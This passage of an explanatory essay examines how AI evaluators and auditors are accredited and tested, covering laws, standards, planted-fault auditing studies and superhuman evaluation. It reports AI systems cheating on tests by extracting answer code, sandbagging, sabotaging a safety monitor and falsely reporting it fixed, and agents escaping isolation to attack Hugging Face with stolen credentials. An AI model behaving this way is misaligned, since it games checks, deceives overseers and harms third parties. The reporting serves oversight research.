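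If California waited for the field to mature, AI companies would continue to decide who counts as a competent evaluator, because they already hire outside evaluators and will keep doing so whatever the state does. Evaluators who displeased the companies might not last long enough to set the standards.

### "We want them to let us back in"

Evaluators worry mostly about depending on the companies they assess. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the laboratories.

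The payment rule in SB 813 does little about this. It stops a company from offering a bonus for a favourable result, but a company unhappy with an honest report can hire another evaluator the next year without breaking any contract. An evaluator also needs access to models, which only the developer can provide, and often a great deal of computing. METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost at $400,000 in tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for use of their models.

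Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe company. If the state assigns one auditor, the company has only that 10% chance of approval. If the company can try auditors until one approves it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 27% with three auditors and 41% with five. Neither California law requires a company to disclose an unfavorable audit, so outsiders might see only the final, favorable one.

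If the state assigned evaluators, companies could not shop for them, and evaluators would lose most of their fear of losing next year's contract. Siegel-Singh suggests another remedy, in which companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for other safeguards. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and they want companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. These groups could find one another's mistakes, which would help outsiders only if the groups could also publish their disagreements.

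Compulsory evaluations have a drawback too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. His organization's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would instead prevent companies from testing for show. Both may be right, because the effect depends on whether the law requires companies only to undergo an audit or to pass a hard one.

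### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies started choosing evaluators while California was still writing its rules. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory for an extended period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

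OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four assessors will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want, and alignment is the field's word for whether a model does what it should.
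- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Goodfire's work sounds closer to consultancy than to auditing. Transluce's is the most relevant here, because it will be examining OpenAI's own examiners.

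Other safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

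That last point is true. It also means OpenAI decided who was competent to assess it, what they would assess and what they could see. The four organizations have good reputations among researchers, and OpenAI would have gained little by choosing evaluators nobody respected, but outsiders can judge the evaluators only by those reputations.

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House in September and met officials again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies would have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. It also reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, about four months before California has to publish its criteria for auditors. When auditors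 apply to the California agency, some will probably cite these contracts as experience.

### Certifiers of AI management systems

A company can already get an accredited certificate through an older route, ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in 2023, covers how organizations manage their development or use of AI. The company hires a certifier, which audits it, returns for checks each year and repeats the full audit every three years.

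National accreditation bodies such as ANAB examine the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers of AI management systems need beyond the general rules, including what their auditors must know. Many of these certifiers already audited companies' information security, so they began auditing AI management systems with established procedures and an accreditor that knew them.

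The first examiners of AI management systems thus got their authority from accreditors who were new to AI and whose own standing depends on peer evaluation. The accreditors judge procedures and staff, so they can tell whether an auditor interviewed the right people and recorded the evidence. The certificate does not show that a model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. An organization with excellent procedures could be certified and still have a dangerous model.

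### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses notified bodies, as EU law already did for products such as lifts and medical devices. A notified body is an organization that a member state has approved to check products against EU law, and the state notifies the European Commission of the approval. The Act requires each state to name an authority to assess applicants, and the state can give this task to its national accreditation body.

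An applicant describes the kinds of AI system it wants to assess and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. If not, it must supply other documents showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object to an accredited applicant and two months to object to any other. This scheme also gives credit to existing assessors, since bodies already approved under other EU product laws can use their existing documents to support an application.

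The requirements concern procedures and staff. A notified body must be independent of the developer it assesses and of that developer's competitors, and must always have enough people with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. The rule about competitors contrasts with California's working groups, but the engineers in those groups will advise on criteria, not assess anybody. The Commission investigates doubts about a notified body's competence, and can suspend or withdraw its approval if the member state does not act.

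European states can therefore object to one another's choices before a body starts work, which California's law does not provide for. Two weeks seems too short for, say, Danish officials to form a view of an AI testing company in Portugal, so they will probably rely on the accreditation certificate.

Notified bodies will also assess fewer AI systems than people might expect. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing among job applicants, developers may check their own systems. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it. The Commission's AI Office oversees the most capable general-purpose models and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them. The Commission selects these experts for their scientific expertise and independence from AI developers, so a public authority judges the first examiners individually.

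### An accreditor built for AI

Existing accreditors know how to check an auditor's procedures but have little experience of AI, so several people have proposed new bodies. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, and a large group of colleagues proposed a tiered accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI companies, in which an auditor of auditors would check their work.

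Tiers could help with the shortage of experience that the Business Software Alliance complained about. A new firm might start with simple audits, and the accreditor could compare its findings with what later came to light before trusting it with harder ones. By then the firm would have a track record that had been checked. But the most dangerous models need good auditors now, before the programme could have promoted anybody to the top tier on results, so it would have to choose its first top-tier auditors by their credentials and reputation.

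The auditor of auditors would resemble the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of public companies. It would start with the same problem one level up, since its first inspectors would almost certainly have to come from the evaluators, the AI companies and the few government bodies that test models. Its value would depend on what the inspectors did. Reading an evaluator's files would show whether it had followed its own procedure. Repeating some of its tests on the same model could show whether its answers were right, but would require the same access that evaluators already struggle to get from developers.

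Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is aimed, as its name suggests, at people who test AI systems, not auditors of company paperwork. Testing is easier to check than auditing because two testers can run the same test on the same system and compare results. An accreditor could send all testers the same systems, as providers of proficiency tests send water samples to laboratories. If it judged testers only on their staff and documents, they would give the public no better assurance than management auditors do.

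The clearinghouse Siegel-Singh proposes would both accredit evaluators and pay them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. Evaluators paid by the clearinghouse would no longer have to worry about the AI companies' goodwill, but they would depend on the clearinghouse's, so an evaluator that thought it had approved a bad method would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Having one body pay evaluators and another accredit them would avoid this problem, but it would require a second institution, and somebody would have to choose its first staff.

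## Testing AI auditors with planted faults

By testing AI evaluators on problems whose answers it already knows, as researchers did with fingerprint examiners, an accreditor could rely less on their credentials. One team trains a model to have a fault, such as a bias towards one country's interests, and auditors who don't know what the fault is then try to find it.

Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) built three with faults that would matter in a hospital. One was biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third towards low doses for Asian patients. They checked for each fault by comparing the model's answers when a case mentioned the relevant patient trait with its answers when the case didn't.

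Because the people who set the test know which faults they planted, they can score the auditors. A team that misses a fault the setters have confirmed could miss a similar one in a model a company is about to release.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, researchers from Anthropic and partner organisations published the first large exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, whether or not users want it. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. The model could state this objective but normally didn't disclose it. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

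Three successes out of four are limited evidence, because all four teams audited the same model with the same fault. If such teams succeeded only a quarter of the time, at least three of four would still succeed about one time in 20. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The exercise therefore could not show whether they would have reported a fault in a model that had none.

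Marks (2025), who helped build the model, later wrote in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that the model was less coherent than realistic models and sometimes confused about its own objective. Its training data included documents that more or less stated the fault, so an auditor who found one of them would understand most of it at once. But he thinks an auditor could try every available technique on this model and still fail.

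### AI agents as auditors

A human team can take such a test only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives these as reasons to use AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a long task. An agent starts each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat a test as often as they like.

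A single agent found the March 2025 model's objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and methods for inspecting the model's internal computations. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

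Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a wider range of faults, so they planted 14 behaviours in 56 models. Their agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and one correct guess was enough to succeed. Even with this generous scoring, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many texts for the audited model to continue.

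Detection rates varied widely between faults. By chatting with the models, the agent identified those that withheld information when users might harm animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but those that agreed with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. It found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. When models grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, agents sometimes mistook this for flattery despite having summaries that described it exactly.

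Extra tools could also mislead the agent. One meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

### Sound models among the faulty ones

All 56 of those models had a planted fault, so the exercise could not measure how often the agent would accuse a sound one.

Egler and colleagues measured both missed harmful models and false alarms. Some companies let customers train a version of a model on their own data, and a few customers might use this to remove its safeguards. The researchers had an agent audit eight harmful versions and five harmless ones 20 times each, giving a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. With the cut-off set to allow 1% false alarms, the agent caught the harmful versions in 56.2% of audits.

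That figure is fragile because there were only 100 audits of harmless versions, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Without the tool for running code, the same agent's detection rate was 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but at a 5% rate the two set-ups were almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.1%. The large gap at 1% probably results from a few audits of harmless versions.

Suppose these rates were exact and 20 models in every 1,000 were faulty. The auditor would flag about 11 of the faulty models and 10 of the sound ones, so almost half of the models it flagged would be sound. It would clear the other 9 faulty models, so a model that passed would have a 0.9% chance of being faulty, down from 2% before the audit.

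Human auditors have done worse than this in a harder test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), researchers from the British government, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means scoring below one's real ability. Two of the five models sandbagged. The test's designers had given two of the other three odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages halfway through an argument, to see whether the auditors would mistake these for signs of sandbagging.

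After 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three sound models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and permission to train the models further. They caught Cedar, whose scores jumped after it trained on a single worked example, and cleared one sound model. But they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so they finished with two of the five right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

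The auditors ran out of time to try the further training on every model and task. The researchers' later analysis suggests that this training would have exposed the second sandbagger, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging. The AI Security Institute, the British government body involved, noted that the promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

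Anthropic's own auditors did much better on an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of the audit the company performs before releasing a model. Three of the five models would sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to conceal it. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor, given two hours, then classified all five models correctly. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it was fixed.

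The agent's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. He was an author of the study and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the test is better evidence about that company's procedure than about auditors in general.

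| Exercise | Auditor | Faults found | Sound models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 exercise | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None in the test |
| Anthropic, same model | AI agents | 13% singly, 42% pooled | None in the test |
| Egler and colleagues | AI agent | 56.2% of audits | 1% of audits |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
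| Treutlein and colleagues | Human with AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | 35.5% to 58.0% of attempts | None in the test |

### How many faults are enough?

The rule of thumb that 30 cases without an error leave room for an error rate of about 10% applies to auditors too, and the exact figure is easy to work out. If an auditor misses a share *p* of faults like the planted ones, and her success on one doesn't affect her success on another, her chance of finding all 30 is

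(1 − *p*)^30

If *p* is 10%, this is about 4%, so a perfect score would be surprising but possible. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

To show with 95% confidence that she misses at most 1% of faults, an auditor has to catch 299 planted faults without a miss, since 0.99^*n* first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If she misses one, she needs 473 faults in total.

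The faults also have to be of different kinds. Repeated attempts at one model measure how reliably an auditor finds that fault, but not how well she finds other kinds. Sheshadri and colleagues made thousands of attempts but covered only 14 behaviours. The false-alarm rate needs its own sample of sound models, and an auditor who examined 30 and falsely accused none would get the same 9.5% bound.

Time limits how many models human auditors can be tested on. The team looking for sandbagging spent 32 hours on each model in the first phase. At that pace, 30 faulty and 30 sound models would take 1,920 hours, or 48 weeks of full-time work for one person. Three hundred faulty models alone would take five years. Most human teams could not take a test that long, but an AI agent could.

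For now, though, an entry examination would be more useful for separating good auditors from fair ones than for identifying nearly perfect ones, since the best agent in the 56-model exercise succeeded in 58% of attempts. With 30 planted faults and a pass mark of 20, an auditor who finds half of such faults would pass about 5% of the time, and one who finds 80% would pass 97% of the time. Requiring all 30 would fail 45% of auditors who miss only 2% of faults.

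All these figures depend on the assumption that faults in real models resemble the planted ones, and running more trials can't make up for any difference between them.

### An examination for evaluators

An accreditor, or an agency like California's that has to write criteria for evaluators, could run an examination along these lines:

1. It commissions models from several setters, some with faults and some without. The setters have to demonstrate each fault to a referee.
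2. Evaluators apply as organisations, with whatever staff and AI agents they normally use. They get the access and the time that they would have in a real audit, and nobody tells them how many models are faulty.
3. For each model, the applicant gives a probability that it is faulty, describes the fault and submits evidence. In the sandbagging exercise, a win required at least 90% on every faulty model, no more than 50% on any sound one, and evidence that the referee found clear.
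4. The examining body counts misses and false alarms separately and publishes both.
5. It also runs a freely available agent on the same models for comparison, like the inexperienced examiners in the bite-mark experiment on pigs.
6. It replaces the models after each sitting.

Testing evaluators on planted faults would meet much of the Business Software Alliance's complaint that California asks for no proof that an evaluator's methods work, without reserving the title for firms with many clients. The founding cohort would not need an exemption, because even the best-known AI evaluators could be tested on faults that someone else had planted. New York's first accountants could not sensibly take an exam they had written themselves.

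A pass would apply only to the methods the evaluator used in the test. An evaluator that replaced its AI agent with a new version should retake the test, because the agent does more of the work than any member of staff.

### Faults that nobody can plant yet

Examiners can test auditors only on faults they know how to build. Treutlein and colleagues built models that sabotaged work openly. They say that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and that their agents have not yet investigated such cases effectively. An evaluator could therefore pass an exam that used only open sabotage and still be unable to detect the disguised kind.

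Marks worries that researchers who test their methods only on planted faults may develop methods that fail on other faults. He suggests adding faults that arose by accident in released models, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. But human auditors would remember that case, and newer AI agents may have been trained on text about it. A company could instead give the examiners a fault it had just discovered and not yet announced, though it might be reluctant to.

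Applicants will also prepare for whatever the examination contains, as accountants could after Broaker published his review manual. Preparation is a bigger problem in AI auditing, which Marks says is usually trivial for someone who knows roughly what the answer is. An evaluator who learned that this year's faults included a secret political loyalty would know what to ask about. Anthropic admits to a milder form of the problem, since it used the March 2025 model both to develop and to test its agents.

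### Who examines the setter?

How the setter builds a fault affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had an average success rate across tools of 51.3% on models made in one way and 22.2% on models made in another, with the same 14 behaviours in both groups. An accreditor could therefore raise or lower the pass rate by its choice of setter.

Wang and colleagues show how a careless setter can spoil a test without noticing. They examined published models that followed a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Training had damaged some of these models so badly that they could answer yes or no but could not give any reason, so an auditor who asked for one learned nothing. Other researchers have found the opposite problem, in which narrow training leaves traces that reveal the fault. Wang and colleagues propose that setters check that the model shows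 the fault, that it is otherwise as capable as the original model, and that its output and internal activity look natural.

Sound models need checking too, because the people who set the test may be wrong to call them sound. Some of Egler and colleagues' harmless versions had accidentally become slightly less safe, so some of the agent's false alarms may have been partly right. Taylor and colleagues left two sound models out of one task because training had lowered their scores on it, and they might have been underperforming in the same way as the sandbaggers.

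Whoever sets the test should also have no stake in the result. The best precedent is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began in 2019 to find hidden triggers in AI models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), teams from NIST and three other research institutions made the test models, and separate teams from universities and companies built the detectors. The testers kept some models back so that the builders could not tune their detectors to them. Methods that worked on one type of AI often failed on another, and the traditional methods failed on large language models.

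A company writing a test for its own auditors has reason to make it easy, while an evaluator writing one for its rivals has reason to make it hard. But the people with the most practice at training frontier models work for the companies, so an accreditor would probably need some of them to help write the tests.

Vouching for the setter is easier than vouching for an auditor, because confirming a fault takes little skill once someone knows what it is. That is also why leaks are so damaging. If the accreditor published each retired model with its answer, outsiders could check that the fault was there, and rival setters could check that the model was otherwise normal. Neither check would show whether the next dangerous fault in a real model will resemble the planted one.

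## Evaluating AI systems that outperform every human examiner

Someone who plants a fault in a model can grade auditors far more skilled than herself, because she knows what the fault is. Evaluators of the most capable AI systems often have no known answer to grade against. They may have to judge research that would have taken people months, done by a system that is better at the work than they are. The seriousness of this problem depends on the task. In chess, the result of the game settles who played better. In mathematics, a small program can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. No comparable check exists for a long research project or for a claim that a model is safe.

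### Chess engines that only play each other

Chess programs, or engines, overtook the best human players about twenty years ago. Ranking them takes no expert, because the rules decide who has won and a child can learn the rules. Engine testers use a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. It predicts player A's average score against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

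A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed number, such as 20, that controls how fast ratings move. A player rated 2,000 has an expected score of 0.24 against a player rated 2,200. If he wins, he scores 1 and gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. Engine testers usually run thousands of games at the same time limits, then calculate the ratings that best fit all the results.

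The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every engine wouldn't change any prediction, so whoever keeps the list has to set its level by convention. Human ratings come from a separate pool of players, who now rarely play the engines on the list. Top players largely stopped playing serious matches against engines on equal terms after Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost to the engine Deep Fritz in 2006. If a list rates an engine at 3,600, the formula predicts that Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2,882, would score about 1.6%, or roughly three draws in a hundred games. There are almost no games between opponents so far apart to support that prediction. An engine that gains 50 points has become better at beating other engines, but nobody can work out from the list what the gain would mean for a human opponent.

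A rating also can't reveal a weakness that no opponent exploits. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any person. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their program didn't play Go well, but it won most of its games by luring KataGo into blunders. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. An examiner of a superhuman player should therefore look for opponents who try to exploit it, as well as strong players.

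The Arena leaderboard uses similar ratings for language models, but people's votes, rather than the rules of a game, decide which model wins. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reported that Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI 1,481 in March 2026. By Elo's formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. These ratings depend entirely on voters' opinions, and voters may ask questions whose answers they cannot judge.

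### Proofs that a small program can check

Lean is a programming language in which people can state a theorem and write out its proof in full detail. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An AI system might search for weeks and find a proof that no mathematician would have thought of, but the kernel checks it as it would check a student's exercise. The check doesn't depend on the system's honesty either, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

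Someone who relies on the result still has to trust Lean's kernel, which is short enough for outsiders to read. Programmers have written independent checkers that can go over the same proof. Anyone using the result also has to check that nobody has added an extra assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if they are natural numbers, and in the main mathematical library any real number divided by zero is 0. An author who overlooks such a convention can write a statement that is easy to prove but has little to do with the intended theorem. Similarly, a company could publish a machine-checked proof that its filter blocks every dangerous request. If the formal definition of "dangerous" is a list of 50 banned phrases, the proof may be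 correct, but the filter will still let through dangerous requests that use other words.

Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, and several people can do it independently if they know both Lean and the subject. Many people could check the statement of a theorem about prime numbers. But nobody has yet written a formal statement of "this model is safe" that other experts would accept, because they would first have to agree on what counts as harm and describe the world in which the model acts.

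Mathematicians also still write most proofs in ordinary prose, which people have to grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a group that met at Harvard to review proofs by AI systems. In two days, they did reviewing that normally takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, and some proofs were borderline. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, some correct proofs were strange or clunky, while others were new and differed significantly from the human authors' proofs. A tired reviewer is most likely to miss a gap in proofs like these.

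### A wrong answer key

FrontierMath, a test for AI systems by the research organisation Epoch AI, seems to avoid the need for graders. Most of its problems are unpublished, and the hardest can take specialists days. A system submits an answer, often a whole number, and gets a point if the answer is correct.

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems.

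The researchers who tested fingerprint examiners knew which prints matched because they had collected the prints. FrontierMath relied on mathematicians to work out its answers, so each answer was only as reliable as the mathematician who derived it and the colleagues who checked it.

The error rate matters most for the strongest systems. If the answer key were wrong for a third of the problems, a system that solved every problem would score about 67%, while one that had memorised the key would score 100%. Memorisation is a realistic worry. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model on them, but outsiders have to rely on its word that it didn't.

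In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Mathematicians could check the flagged errors without trusting the AI system, because confirming an error is easier than finding one. A review like this can still miss a mistake that both the AI system and the problem's author make. Publishing problems also helps to catch errors. A reader of one early public example pointed out a formula that made no sense, and the problem's author agreed and fixed it. Outside readers can't do this for the private problems, which Epoch AI keeps secret so that developers can't train on them.

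### Three time horizons for one model

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR tests AI agents on over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimates each agent's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time.

A strong enough model can outgrow the tasks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested for OpenAI in June 2026, caused a different problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted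 such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and more runs wouldn't settle which one to use. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as success credits the model for exploiting a flaw in the test, which is a real skill but not the one METR meant to measure.

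Writing longer tasks would be expensive. A 270-hour task takes a person nearly seven weeks at 40 hours a week. METR would need about four years of skilled work to time one person on each of 30 such tasks, and the tasks might be too easy for a new model before anyone had finished them.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

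METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and so would probably notice worse. It also thought a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to hide them. This is reasonable, but it means an examiner can't say which result would be good news. METR thought that telling a model with few faults from one that hides them would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers don't get when they examine a finished model before release.

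### Investigators who needed the suspect's help

METR did investigate inside OpenAI after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why the agents did this.

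The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Nobody could read all that in six days, so they used free credits from OpenAI to have agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Stan described the analyst as a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Sol itself took part, producing 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set. The investigators could not question the model that produced the other 1,074 because OpenAI had locked it away.

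The AI analysts made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst that summarised this episode did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

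The investigators could check the work themselves on narrower questions. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also tested their method of reconstructing times against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. An ordinary programmer could repeat either check. But the investigators often had to defer to Sol when judging, from long and confusing texts, what the agents were trying to do and how deceptive they were.

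According to The Decoder, METR has said that for a thorough investigation, investigators must be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. More access would make METR less dependent on the evidence the company selects, but it would also give investigators more to read, and so probably more to hand over to AI.

### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

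In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task. Anthropic rated 26% of its August AI research work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February.

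Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledged that its own models did the rating. A model could overrate or underrate work like its own, and outsiders cannot tell which. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's view that other developers could produce the same index with third-party validation. Outsiders could provide this validation by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings.

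A later study by METR looked at how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, with the effort of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's employees were much more confident. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls they estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Experts can evidently be poor judges of how much a machine helps them with their own job.

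METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the evidence could show others how to go faster.

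A reader therefore has to trust METR, much as the patient trusts the surgical board. There is some evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

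### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. They usually cannot test supervision of superhuman systems directly, so they have a weak supervisor oversee a stronger system on questions whose answers they already know.

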